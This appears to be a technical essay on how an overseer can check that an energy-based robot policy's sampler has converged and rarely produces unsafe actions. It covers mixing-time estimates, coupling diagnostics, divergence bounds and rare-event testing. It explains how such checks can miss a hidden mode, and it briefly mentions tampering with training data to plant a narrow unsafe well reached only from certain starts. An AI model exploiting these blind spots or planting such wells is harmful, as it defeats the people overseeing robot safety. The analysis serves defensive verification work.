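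Let π_min be the stationary probability of the rarest state. The first version of the method needed a path of about 1/(γ³π_min) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Levin and Peres (2016), in *Estimating the Spectral Gap of a Reversible Markov Chain*, reduced this to

about 1/(γ · π_min) steps.

One method estimates a chain's spectral gap by keeping only every second state, then every fourth, and so on, until the thinned chain mixes fast enough for its gap to be easy to measure. It then converts the result back to the gap of the original chain.

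In the two-valley example, if each valley counts as one state, the gap is about 1/117,000 and the rarer state has a probability of 5%. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives 2.3 million steps to estimate how slowly the chain mixes, but the policy runs the chain for only 100 steps. For a chain with a gap of 0.01 and a state with a probability of one in three million, the formula gives 300 million steps. At 500 steps a second, a policy would need a week to run them for a single observation.

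Any test depends to some extent on rare states. Suppose two chains each move from state A to state B with probability one in a million. One leaves B almost at once, while the other stays there for a million steps on average. The two chains look identical until a path from A reaches B, and a path of 250,000 steps misses B 78% of the time. More generally, Hsu and colleagues prove that for any estimator that sees only 250,000 steps, there is a two-state chain on which its estimate of the gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. That chain has a gap of at least 1/2, and its rarer state has a probability of at least one in a million.

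One can also calculate a confidence interval for the mixing time from the path alone. This doesn't contradict Matsui Smola's theorem, because the method uses the full list of states to detect when the path hasn't visited some of them. An overseer of a continuous policy doesn't have such a list.

Dividing the action space into cells doesn't help much. A grid with 100 intervals in each of 12 dimensions has 10^24 cells, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−24, and the formula gives at least 10^24 steps. This number grows without limit as the cells shrink. Larger cells are less rare, but the theorem then generally doesn't apply, because it requires a Markov chain and the next cell depends on where in the current cell the action lies.

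An overseer can also restart the chain from any state, and Hsu and colleagues note that this makes testing easier. But the amount of testing needed still grows with the number of states.

Later methods remove some of these restrictions. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (Wolfer and Alquier, 2026) describes estimators for non-reversible chains, which include most uncorrected Langevin chains. Wolfer and Alquier's own method estimates how fast a chain mixes on average when its starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution. It needs a path length that doesn't depend on π_min, and it extends to some chains with infinitely many discrete states.

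Rare starts hardly affect this average, which makes it easier to estimate but less useful for safety. In the two-valley example, 95% of stationary starts are in the safe valley, where the chain is soon only about 0.05 from its stationary distribution. The other 5% are in the unsafe valley and stay about 0.95 away. The average distance is therefore only about 0.1 after a few dozen steps, even though the actual policy, which draws its starts uniformly, returns an unsafe action 49% of the time, compared with 5% under the stationary distribution.

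### Does a learned energy deserve more optimism?

These results concern the worst chains in a broad class, and the chain in a real policy may be much easier to test. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that even if P ≠ NP, software could still solve the logic problems people care about. Training is also very unlikely to encode a hard logic problem in an energy function by accident.

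The comparison with logic solvers is weaker than it looks, because users can check a solver's answers. They can substitute a proposed solution into the formula, and many solvers also produce a proof when there is no solution. Years of checked answers are good evidence that solvers work on practical problems. When a convergence test wrongly reports "close", the draws may show no sign of the mistake, so a long record of passes isn't the same kind of evidence that the test works.

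A chain can mix slowly on a learned energy that contains no hidden puzzle. Two low-energy regions separated by a high-energy barrier are enough, and developers choose energy-based policies partly because they can represent several separate good actions. Training on short chains doesn't reliably prevent slow mixing, because it doesn't constrain later steps, as Nijkamp and colleagues found.

For these reasons, an overseer shouldn't assume that a chain sampling from an unrestricted learned energy mixes quickly. Fast mixing is much more plausible when the designer restricts the network to energies with a known property, such as a single valley, because this excludes the hard examples. The worst case matters most when someone might want to defeat the test, for example by tampering with the training data to create a narrow well that chains reach only from certain starting points.

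### If the developer supplies a proof

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so the overseer could ask the developer to prove that the chain converges. Whether the developer can do so depends on the exact convergence claim.

Slow mixing has a simple interactive proof. A critic names two starts. The overseer secretly picks one at random, runs the chain from it for t steps and shows the critic only the final state. The critic then guesses which start the overseer used. If the two output distributions are a distance D apart, the critic can guess correctly with probability at most ½ + D/2. A critic who is right 95% of the time over many rounds has therefore shown that D is at least about 0.9, so the output distribution from at least one of the starts is still about 0.45 or more from the stationary distribution. In the two-valley example, the critic could name −1 and 1 and win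 almost every round by looking at the sign of the final action.

Fast mixing from every start is harder to prove. A general method for giving short, checkable proofs of fast mixing would also give short, checkable proofs that unsatisfiable logical formulas have no solution. Complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, even when the checker can question the prover for a fixed number of rounds. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the formula, interactive proofs always exist, but the known ones can require an impractical amount of computation from the prover.

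For a given starting state, Bhatnagar and colleagues show that interactive proofs exist for both "close" and "far". To prove "close", the prover must report how many outputs both of two circuits produce from at least a given number of random inputs. The checker can test these counts by random sampling, but no practical method is known for computing them for a large circuit. The proof also assumes a correct t_max, which an overseer of a learned energy usually doesn't know.

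A developer could still choose an energy and a convergence proof together. The proof might establish a lower limit on the energy's curvature for every observation, and the theorems for single-valley energies would then give how many steps are enough. The overseer would only have to check the proof and confirm that it describes the deployed sampler.

AI is making such proofs easier to find. According to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), models now find mathematical proofs themselves and fill in the details of human ones. But better proof search can't help if the chain mixes slowly. When a developer offers no proof, the overseer can't tell whether the chain is slow or the proof is hard to find.

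## Which methods give a proven bound on the distance to the target?

Some methods for showing that a chain converges give a theorem about the chain, while others give an estimate calculated from random runs, which can miss a mode just as R-hat can. Coupling, probably the most practical method, combines a theorem with an estimate, so its result is easily mistaken for a proof.

Most of these methods bound the distance to the chain's stationary distribution π. For an uncorrected Langevin chain, the step size makes π differ from the target, so the overseer must add the resulting error to the bound.

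### Drift and minorisation

The standard recipe for a theorem has two conditions, which Yang and Rosenthal (2017), in *Complexity Results for MCMC Derived from Quantitative Bounds*, write out in full. The drift condition uses a function V(a) that is small near the centre and large far from it. From every action a, the expected value of V after one step must satisfy

E[V(a_new)] ≤ λV(a) + b, with λ < 1.

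The minorisation condition concerns a central region C, where V(a) ≤ d. For every a in C, the distribution of the next action must contain a common part:

P(a, ·) ≥ ε · ν(·), where ν is one fixed distribution.

The argument compares two copies of the chain, one started by the policy and one started from π. The drift condition brings both copies back to C repeatedly. Each time both are in C, they can take the same next action with probability ε, and after that they can move together. If d is greater than 2b/(1 − λ), the theorem uses these constants to give an explicit bound on the total variation distance, and the bound shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

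The bound is proven but often very loose. For the Gaussian toy chain with V(a) = a², λ is 0.95², or 0.9025, and b is the noise variance, 0.1, so C must extend at least from −1.43 to 1.43. The next-step distributions from opposite ends of that region overlap by only about two parts in 100,000. For a chain started at 3, even with the best choice of d, the theorem guarantees a distance of 0.01 to the target only after about 200 million steps, while the chain reaches that distance in 93.

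Treating ten steps as one lowers the guarantee to about 2,500 steps. This works here because the ten-step distribution is a known Gaussian. Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization*, say this approach is usually impossible for complicated chains.

Qin and Hobert also show that a sharper proof from the same two conditions would still give a loose bound. Their example is a ten-dimensional Gaussian chain with a convergence rate of 0.5, which means that in the long run its distance to the target halves at every step. A careful application of the recipe gives a rate of 0.99993, and no bound that uses only the constants in the two conditions can go below 0.922. Shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes 7 steps at the true rate, about 66,000 at 0.99993 and 57 at 0.922. As the dimension grows, the best obtainable rate tends to 1, while the true rate stays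 at 0.5. They prove a similar result for Metropolis-corrected Langevin when the coordinates are independent. The region C has to hold a good share of the probability and also be small enough for steps from its opposite edges to overlap, and in high dimensions there may be no such region.

Yang and Rosenthal relax the drift condition by leaving out "bad" states that the chain rarely visits. For one statistical sampler, this gives a bound on the number of steps that doesn't grow with the dimension. But their proof uses that sampler's formulas, and a trained network has no comparable structure. Restricting actions to a box makes the drift condition unnecessary, since C can be the whole box, but the minorisation condition is still a problem because steps from distant points barely overlap. Opposite corners of a 12-dimensional box from −1 to 1 are 22 standard deviations of noise apart when h =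 0.1. Ignoring the gradient and any clipping, the distributions of the next step from those corners overlap by about one part in 10^27.

Theorems specific to Langevin chains give better bounds when the energy is convex. *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2015) derives explicit total variation bounds for that case. *Non-asymptotic convergence bounds for modified tamed unadjusted Langevin algorithm in non-convex setting* (2022) covers energies with several valleys, but its constants grow at least like exp(LR²/8) at temperature 1, where L is a smoothness constant and R is a radius. With L = 40 and R = 2, that factor is about 500 million.

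Minorisation does work neatly for independence Metropolis–Hastings, which draws every proposal from a fixed distribution Q. Suppose p(a)/Q(a) never exceeds M. Wherever the chain is, it proposes a′ with density Q(a′) and accepts with probability at least p(a′)/(M·Q(a′)), so it moves to a′ with density at least p(a′)/M. The condition therefore holds everywhere, with ε = 1/M and ν = p, and

TV(q_K, p) ≤ (1 − 1/M)^K.

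Brown uses this argument on the region where the ratio is bounded. In the two-valley example, with proposals drawn uniformly from [−2, 2], M is about 14. A hundred steps then provably bring the chain within 0.0005 of p, whereas 100 Langevin steps leave it at least 0.44 away. The method doesn't scale to actions with many coordinates. With 12 coordinates, each with its own copy of the two-valley energy, M would be about 50 trillion. The proof also requires a true lower limit on the energy, because an undiscovered deep well would make M larger than assumed.

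### Making two chains meet

Coupling means running two chains with related random numbers so that they end up at the same action. Suppose X has distribution q_K and Y has distribution π, however the two depend on each other. Then for any set B,

q_K(B) − π(B) = P(X in B) − P(Y in B) ≤ P(X in B and Y not in B) ≤ P(X ≠ Y).

Since this holds for every B, the total variation distance is at most P(X ≠ Y). This is the coupling inequality.

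In the toy case, let X start at 3 and draw Y's start from π. If both chains use the same noise, the gap between them shrinks by 5% a step but never reaches zero. So at the last step we change the rule. X draws its next action as usual, and Y takes the same value with the highest probability that still leaves Y's own distribution correct. This is a maximal coupling. For two Gaussians with standard deviation √0.1 and means a distance g apart, it fails with probability

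2Φ(g / (2√0.1)) − 1.

After K steps, g averages about 3 × 0.95^K, and the chance of failure falls below 0.01 at K = 116. The coupling proof therefore needs 116 steps, which is far fewer than 200 million but more than the true number, 93.

With a real policy, nobody can start Y from π. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, solve this by comparing the chain with a later version of itself. Both chains start as the policy does, but X first runs L steps alone. The pair then moves together until a time τ when X_τ equals Y_(τ−L), and after that the chains stay equal. The distance from q_t to π is at most the distance from q_t to q_(t+L), plus the distance from there to q_(t+2L), and so on. Each of these is at most the probability that the pair hasn't met yet. Adding them up gives

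TV(q_t, π) ≤ E[max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)],

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Running the sampler in coupled pairs suits a neural energy well because it requires no curvature constants and no normalizing constant Z. The overseer only has to be able to run the pairs, which takes roughly twice the computation of a single chain. For a chain with an accept/reject correction, both copies propose the same action as often as possible and use the same random number to accept or reject it.

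However, a long meeting time can reflect a poor coupling rather than slow mixing. In *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé, 2017), average meeting times on strongly correlated Gaussians seemed to grow exponentially with dimension under a simple maximal coupling. For the same underlying chain, the growth looked closer to linear when failed attempts to make the two copies meet used mirror-image noise instead.

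### When every pair meets in the same valley

The inequality is a theorem, but the overseer has to estimate its right-hand side by averaging over a finite number of pairs of chains. Biswas and colleagues show how this estimate can be wrong, using a target with two equal Gaussian modes, at −4 and 4, and chains that start near 10. With a lag of one step, all of the first 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer mode. When they ran 5,000 pairs, the chains in a few pairs separated before meeting and took far longer to meet, which completely changed the estimated bound. A lag of 18,000 steps gave consistent results because one chain had time to reach the other mode before the pairing began.

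Jacob and colleagues met the same problem with a related method, which estimates averages under π. For any quantity f, with a lag of one step, the expected value of

f(X_k) + Σ [f(X_t) − f(Y_(t−1))], summed from t = k + 1 to τ − 1,

is exactly the average of f under π. If f is 1 for unsafe actions and 0 for others, this estimates π(B) without Z. On the same two-mode target, 1,000 runs gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.799 to 0.816 for the chance of an action above 3. The true value is 0.421. Another 9,000 runs gave an interval from −0.353 to 1.595, which is useless but at least looks it.

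The two-valley policy would also have this problem if it started every chain at −1. Its output after 100 steps is about 0.05 from p, because it almost never reaches the unsafe valley, so the true right-hand side must be at least 0.05. But nearly all of that value comes from extremely rare pairs in which one chain crosses the ridge before the two meet, and they then stay apart for something like 100,000 steps. With 1,000 short-lag pairs, the overseer would almost certainly see none of these and would estimate a distance of zero.

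The overseer can bound how much the output distribution changes over L steps. If all 1,000 pairs have met by a given step, the chance of a pair not having met by then is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the output distributions at two times L steps apart differ by at most that much. This shows that the output distribution isn't changing quickly, but not that it is close to the target, because a chain stuck in one valley also passes.

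Corenflos and Dau (2025), in *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, extend the idea to other measures of distance. They run many chains and give each a weight proportional to the target density divided by the initial density at its starting point. When two chains meet, each takes the average of their two weights. The unevenness of the resulting weights gives an upper bound on the distance, but only in the limit of infinitely many chains. With a single chain, the formula always gives zero. Corenflos and Dau prove a correction for finite numbers of chains, but it includes convergence constants that an overseer usually won't know. If no chain starts where a mode of the target would give it a large weight, the weights can even out without revealing that mode.

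### Exact draws

Perfect samplers draw exactly from the target π, so the distance is zero. One example is Propp and Wilson's coupling from the past (1996), which finds the current action of a chain treated as having run forever. It fixes the random numbers for the last K steps and uses them to run the chain from every possible starting action. If all the runs end at the same action, the starting action makes no difference, and that final action is an exact draw from π. Otherwise the method goes back 2K steps, keeping the old random numbers for the most recent K, and tries again. Running the chains forwards until they all merge and returning the action where they meet doesn't guarantee an exact draw, because chains may be more likely to merge at some actions than others.

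This method takes longer on a slow chain, but its draws remain exact if the overseer lets every run finish. In the two-valley example, copies from opposite valleys would have to merge, which takes on the order of 100,000 steps. Abandoning long runs would bias the draws towards actions that the method finds quickly.

If the steps preserve order, the developer only has to follow the chains from the lowest and highest starting points to cover every start. A network over 12-dimensional actions generally has no such order. The developer would then have to track a region guaranteed to contain every copy of the chain, and would also need steps that make the copies meet exactly, not just come close.

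Rejection sampling is simpler and doesn't use a chain. If the energy is provably at least m everywhere in a box, the policy draws an action uniformly from the box, keeps it with probability exp(m − E(a)), and otherwise tries again. The action it keeps is an exact draw from p restricted to the box. In the two-valley example this takes about 14 tries on average, far less work than running Langevin until it crosses the ridge. With 12 independent copies of that energy, it would take about 50 trillion tries, the same number that made the minorisation bound useless. Even in one dimension, 5% of the actions it returns are unsafe, because p itself gives unsafe actions that probability.

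### Stein discrepancies and bidirectional Monte Carlo

Stein discrepancies test draws against an energy without needing Z. In one dimension, for any smooth bounded function f, integration by parts gives

E_p[f′(a) − E′(a)f(a)] = 0.

The overseer averages the expression in brackets over the policy's actions. An average clearly different from zero shows that the actions don't come from p. A Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a class of functions. Some versions have a closed formula that compares every pair of draws, so N draws need N gradients of the network and about N² comparisons, which each take little compute.

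The test is weak at detecting the error that matters most here, a wrong split of actions between the valleys. Suppose a sampler reproduces the shape of each valley perfectly but puts half its actions in each, when p puts 5% in the unsafe one. The total variation distance is 0.45. The contributions from the two valleys cancel except at the ridge, where p has almost no density, so for a function f no larger than 1 the average is at most about 0.0003. If f is close to 1 across both valleys, the overseer would need hundreds of millions of draws to distinguish that value from noise. A function concentrated on the ridge avoids some of the noise, but hardly any draws land there.

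Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds Z, the normalizing constant of the target p, from above and below. The forward run starts from a simple distribution and moves through intermediate ones to p, multiplying density ratios into a weight. The average weight is exactly Z. Because weights can't be negative, a weight exceeds 100Z at most 1% of the time, so one weight divided by 100 is a lower limit on Z with at least 99% probability. Running the procedure backwards from an exact draw of p gives weights whose average is 1/Z, and the same argument then gives an upper limit on Z. The expected gap between the two estimates of log Z also bounds the Jeffreys divergence between the forward run's output and p.

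The backward run must start from an exact draw from the target, which a developer with a trained energy doesn't have. The developer can get an exact draw by using an artificial energy instead, but, as with simulation-based calibration, that only tests the code and settings. If rejection sampling can produce an exact draw from the trained energy, the policy may as well use rejection sampling to choose its actions.

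| Method | What it requires | What it gives | Can it miss a mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and minorisation | Proven inequalities covering every action | A theorem bounding the distance | No |
| Coupled pairs | A way to make two chains meet | An estimate of a proven bound | Yes |
| Coupling from the past | Control over every possible start | Exact draws | No, if every run finishes |
| Rejection sampling | A proven lower limit on the energy | Exact draws | No |
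| Stein discrepancy | Gradients and many draws | An estimate of the mismatch | Yes |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | An exact draw from p | Limits on Z with a stated probability | Not with a true exact draw |

### From a distance to a chance of unsafe actions

A total variation distance of 0.01 still allows a 1% chance of an unsafe action. This distance alone can't give a tighter bound, because a sampler that moves 1% of its probability into the unsafe set B is also at distance 0.01 from the target p. To get one, the overseer needs a measure that penalises putting probability where p has almost none.

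The χ² divergence does this, because 1 + χ² is the average of (q_K/p)² under p. Writing q_K as (q_K/p) · p and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

q_K(B) = ∫_B (q_K/p) p da ≤ √(∫ (q_K/p)² p da) · √(∫_B p da) = √((1 + χ²) · p(B)).

Even for a perfect sampler, with χ² = 0, this allows √p(B). Applying the same inequality to the difference between q_K and p removes that defect:

q_K(B) ≤ p(B) + √(χ² · p(B)).

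If the density ratio q_K/p never exceeds M, then integrating over B gives the strongest result, q_K(B) ≤ M · p(B).

For comparison, let p be a standard Gaussian on actions between −10 and 10, and let B be the set of actions above 5.61, so that p(B) = 10⁻⁸. Let q_K be the same Gaussian shifted up by 0.025, so that its total variation distance from p is 0.01.

| What the overseer has proved | Value | Resulting limit on q_K(B) |
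|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| χ² divergence, first formula | 0.00063 | 1 in 10,000 |
| χ² divergence, second formula | 0.00063 | 2.5 in a million |
| Largest density ratio | 1.28 | 1.3 in 100 million |
| Exact value | – | 1.2 in 100 million |

Only the density ratio meets a one-in-a-million requirement. The first χ² formula and the density-ratio bound belong to one family, based on the Rényi divergence of order α > 1. With R_α = (∫ q_K^α p^(1−α) da)^(1/(α−1)), the general bound is

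q_K(B) ≤ (R_α · p(B))^((α−1)/α).

Setting α = 2 gives the first χ² formula, and letting α go to infinity gives the density ratio. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this property probability preservation and notes that the bound often doesn't improve steadily with α, so several orders are worth trying. In the Gaussian example, an order of about 240 gives a bound within 1% of the exact value. The upper bound in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) is informative only if the relative entropy of q_K from p is below −log p(B), which is 18.4 here.

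Cryptographers have also had to choose between Rényi divergence and total variation distance. FALCON, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST selected in 2022, signs messages by sampling from a Gaussian on a grid of points. According to Jackson and Miller (2026), in *Bounding the security of the FALCON signature scheme*, its designers chose its parameters by limiting the Rényi divergence from the ideal distribution, instead of the more conventional total variation distance. Jackson and Miller give this choice as one reason the scheme's security proof was harder than its designers expected, since the standard argument didn't carry over directly. A bound on the Rényi divergence implies one on total variation, as *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) explains, so an overseer who needs both bounds can start from the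 Rényi divergence.

A bound on the χ² divergence has to come from a theorem. If the chain has spectral gap γ, its χ² divergence from π is multiplied by at most (1 − γ)² at each step. With γ = 0.01, a starting χ² of one million and π(B) = 10⁻⁸, guaranteeing that the probability of B is at most one in a million takes about 1,150 steps using χ² and about 2,000 using total variation. The saving is smaller than the table might suggest, because both distances fall exponentially. An overseer with a proven gap can run the chain for longer, so the choice of measure matters most when the number of steps is fixed.

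Estimating χ² from the policy's own actions won't work. Skorski (2017) proves in *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences* that the number of draws needed has no general limit, because it depends on events that are very unlikely under the reference distribution. Unsafe actions are meant to be that unlikely under p. If p(B) = 10⁻⁸ and the policy returns an unsafe action once in 10,000 decisions, those actions alone add about 1 to χ², yet a sample of 10,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The standard χ² estimate from Corenflos and Dau's coupling method doesn't help either, because it measures p relative to q_K. It therefore limits p(B) in terms of q_K(B), but the overseer needs a limit on q_K(B) in terms of p(B).

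### A bound that needs no convergence

The density-ratio bound is much easier to prove than convergence because it doesn't require the chain to have mixed. Suppose the starting distribution satisfies q_0 ≤ M · p everywhere, and the chain leaves p unchanged, as a Metropolis-corrected chain does. Applying one step to both sides preserves the inequality and leaves M · p unchanged, so q_1 ≤ M · p. Repeating this argument gives q_K ≤ M · p for any number of steps K.

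Z cancels as well. The smallest valid M is Z times the maximum of q_0(a)exp(E(a)), while p(B) is the integral of exp(−E) over B divided by Z. Multiplying them gives

q_K(B) ≤ max[q_0(a) exp(E(a))] · ∫_B exp(−E(a)) da.

In the two-valley example, if a corrected chain starts at a point drawn uniformly between −1.1 and −0.9, the bound is 12% for every K, compared with a chance of 5% under p. The bound is far above the true chance after 100 steps, but it would hold even if the ridge were ten times as high.

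The chain has to start from a random action. A corrected chain that starts from a fixed action may reject every proposal, so it has some probability of still being exactly there, which makes the density ratio infinite. Starting from a random point in a small box around that action avoids this. Starting from the previous action works only if the overseer can also bound that action's density. Since M is never below 1, the bound can't show that a policy is safer than p, even when a short chain from a safe start is safer.

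### What remains to be shown about p

Every bound in this family requires a limit on p(B), or at least on the integral of exp(−E) over B. Calculating p(B) exactly requires Z, but an upper limit on p(B) requires only a lower limit on Z, which is easier to get. For any region S, Z is at least the volume of S times exp(−max E over S). A forward annealing run also gives a lower limit, with a stated probability. If either method misses a mode, the estimate of Z is too low and the limit on p(B) is too high, which is the safe direction.

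The integral over B is harder, because a narrow well that sampling misses would make the true value higher than the estimate. The overseer needs a proven minimum of the energy over all of B. With that,

p(B) ≤ [volume(B) / volume(S)] · exp(max E over S − min E over B).

If a corrected chain starts uniformly in S, the same expression also limits q_K(B).

In 12 dimensions, this can be very hard to achieve because the volumes can differ so much. Suppose B fills 1% of the box of allowed actions, and S is a smaller box a tenth as wide as the full box in each direction. B then has ten billion times the volume of S, so a limit of one in a million requires every action in B to have an energy at least 37 units above every action in S. If the network of Florence and colleagues kept every component of its gradient between -1 and 1, as their training encouraged, its energy could vary by at most 24 across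 the whole box.

A small p(B) also depends on the network having learned that the actions in B are bad. If the demonstrations never included a person standing near the robot, reaching forward may have low energy because nothing in training raised it. A proof of convergence would then show that the policy reaches forward with the probability that p assigns to it.

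## Can the actions be tested directly, without convergence?

An overseer can estimate q_K(B|s), the chance of an unsafe action, by running the policy many times on one observation with fresh random numbers and counting the unsafe actions. This doesn't require convergence, because each run gives an independent draw from q_K even if the chain stops far from its target. However, verifying a very low limit takes a huge number of runs, and the result covers only the observations tested.

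In the two-valley example, where four long chains can pass every standard diagnostic, 300 fresh runs of the policy from random starts would produce about 147 unsafe actions, enough to estimate the true rate of 49% to within about six percentage points. Even with only 20 runs, the chance that every action would be safe is about 1 in 700,000.

The test runs must use the same sampling procedure as the deployed policy, including how starting points are drawn, how moves are clipped and when the chain stops. Successive states of one chain don't count as independent samples. If the policy starts each chain from its previous action, a count made from one starting point doesn't apply to other starting points.

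### The exact bound

Write θ for q_K(B|s). The chance that n independent draws are all safe is (1 − θ)^n. This is below 5% whenever θ is above

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An overseer who sees no unsafe actions can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that θ is at most U. 95% confidence means that the method gives a false limit in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true rate is. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, U is about 3/n (the rule of three). For example, if none of 300 draws is unsafe, U is about 1%.

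If k of the draws are unsafe, the limit is the value of U that solves

Σ C(n,i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that it holds for every n, with no assumption that the sample is large. When n is large and k is small, the limits are roughly as follows.

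| Unsafe actions in n draws | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6.9/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9.2/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 11.2/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 16.5/n |

Higher confidence is fairly cheap, but a lower limit is expensive, because halving it doubles the number of draws.

Tests on physical robots usually have far too few trials to establish low failure rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports that 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the true success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials.

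### A billion clean draws

Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and the overseer tolerates one unsafe action in 10,000 hours. The robot takes 36,000 actions an hour, so the limit per action is

10⁻⁴ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹.

By the rule of three, the overseer needs about 1.08 billion draws with no unsafe actions. Making them at the robot's speed would take 3.4 years. If the overseer can tell whether an action is unsafe from the observation and the action alone, a computer can make the draws without the robot. Running 10,000 chains at once, each at the robot's speed, it would finish in three hours. With 100 steps per chain, it would evaluate the gradient 108 billion times for a single observation.

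An acceptable policy can easily fail this test. If its true rate of unsafe actions is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing none in 1.08 billion draws. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

Safety engineers have known about this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that showing a rate below one death per billion hours takes a multiple of a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single vehicle. Overseers of sampling policies have an easier task when they can test in software,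 but they still have to repeat the test for every observation that matters.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with limited prior beliefs. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure before testing that the policy can't act unsafely on this observation. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above the limit ε. After n clean draws, the probability that the rate exceeds ε is then

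0.1x / (0.9 + 0.1x), where x = (1 − ε)^n.

This falls to 5% after about 0.75/ε draws, or 270 million in the robot example. The reduction in draws depends entirely on the initial 90%, so the overseer needs separate evidence for that figure.

### From one action to an hour of operation

The hourly limit can be divided by the number of actions because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events are dependent (the union bound). The limit per action must still hold for every observation and start that the robot could encounter during the hour.

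The error probabilities also add up across tests. If an overseer tests 1,000 observations at 95% confidence each, as many as 50 of the limits could be false on average. To be 95% confident in all of them, the overseer can allow each test an error probability of 0.05/1,000. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this method to compare several robot policies at once. The limit for each observation rises from 3/n to 9.9/n, so the robot example needs 3.6 billion draws per observation and 3.6 trillion altogether.

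Testing whole hours of operation avoids adding up limits for separate actions. To show that fewer than one hour in 10,000 contains an unsafe action, the overseer needs 30,000 hours without one, which contain 1.08 billion actions. This bounds the average rate of unsafe hours over the situations the robot normally meets. A policy could meet this limit and still always act unsafely in a situation that arises once in 360 million actions, and anyone who could create that situation could trigger the unsafe action at will.

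### Steering the noise towards failures

Ordinary counting is inefficient for rare events because almost every run is safe. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. This suits the unrolled sampler, the K steps written out as one fixed computation whose inputs are the observation, the start and the noise. Nobody can write down the density of q_K, but the density φ of the start and noise together is a simple formula if the policy draws its start at random. The overseer draws these inputs, x, from a different density r and gives each unsafe result the weight

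w(x) = φ(x) / r(x).

Safe results count as zero. The average is then an unbiased estimate of q_K(B|s), as long as r gives some probability to every input that leads to an unsafe action.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the policy's action is a single standard Gaussian number and any action above 5 is unsafe, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 350 million ordinary draws. If the overseer shifts the distribution's centre from 0 to 5 and weights the results to correct for the shift, about 570 draws are enough.

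The method can also fail without warning. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a Gaussian with a failure region on each side, when the tester steers towards only one. If actions below −4 are also unsafe in the example above, the true unsafe rate rises to about one in 31,000, more than 100 times as high. But the shifted distribution produces an action below −4 only about once in 10^19 draws, so the test still gives one in 3.5 million, with a misleadingly small error bar.

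A tester who knew every failure region could cover them all, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that an efficient test distribution often needs several modes. Adaptive methods try to learn that distribution from the failures they find, so they can't learn about a region where they have found none. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that they need many examples of failure to learn the distribution.

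Long sequences cause another difficulty, because the weight is a product over all the steps. If steering multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1 at each step, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by making the steering depend on the system's current state. On four sequential systems, this gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

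Multilevel splitting leaves the noise distribution alone and breaks the rare event into more common ones. The overseer chooses a score that measures progress towards the unsafe set, and a series of levels for the score. In the two-valley policy that always starts at −1, the score could be how far right the chain has moved. The overseer runs 1,000 chains, saves the current action and step number of each one that reaches the first level, and continues copies of those with fresh noise. The last level is an unsafe action at the final step. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives the estimate as a product,

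q_K(B|s) ≈ (S₁/M) · (S₂/M) · … · (S_J/M),

where S_j of the M runs at stage j reach the next level. If a tenth succeed at each of nine stages, the product is one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per stage, the overseer needs only 9,000 partial runs for a standard error of about 28%, assuming that the runs at each stage are independent.

The score has to measure progress along the routes that chains take to failure. If it measures only how close a gripper is to a person, the method copies chains that head straight for the person, even if a high-energy ridge blocks their way. It also drops chains that first move away, although they may be on the only open route. Designing a good score therefore requires detailed knowledge of the failure region. *SCARCE* (2026) describes this requirement as the main bottleneck and proposes learning the region's shape from data instead. Arief and colleagues warn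 that splitting, like importance sampling, can underestimate the failure rate with no sign that the estimate is wrong.

Their own method aims for an upper limit on the failure probability rather than an exact estimate. It trains a classifier to enclose the whole failure region, then estimates the probability of that larger region. This works if the failure region has a property called orthogonal monotonicity, which roughly means that increasing any input can never turn a failure into a success. There is no reason to expect this property for a sampler with several valleys.

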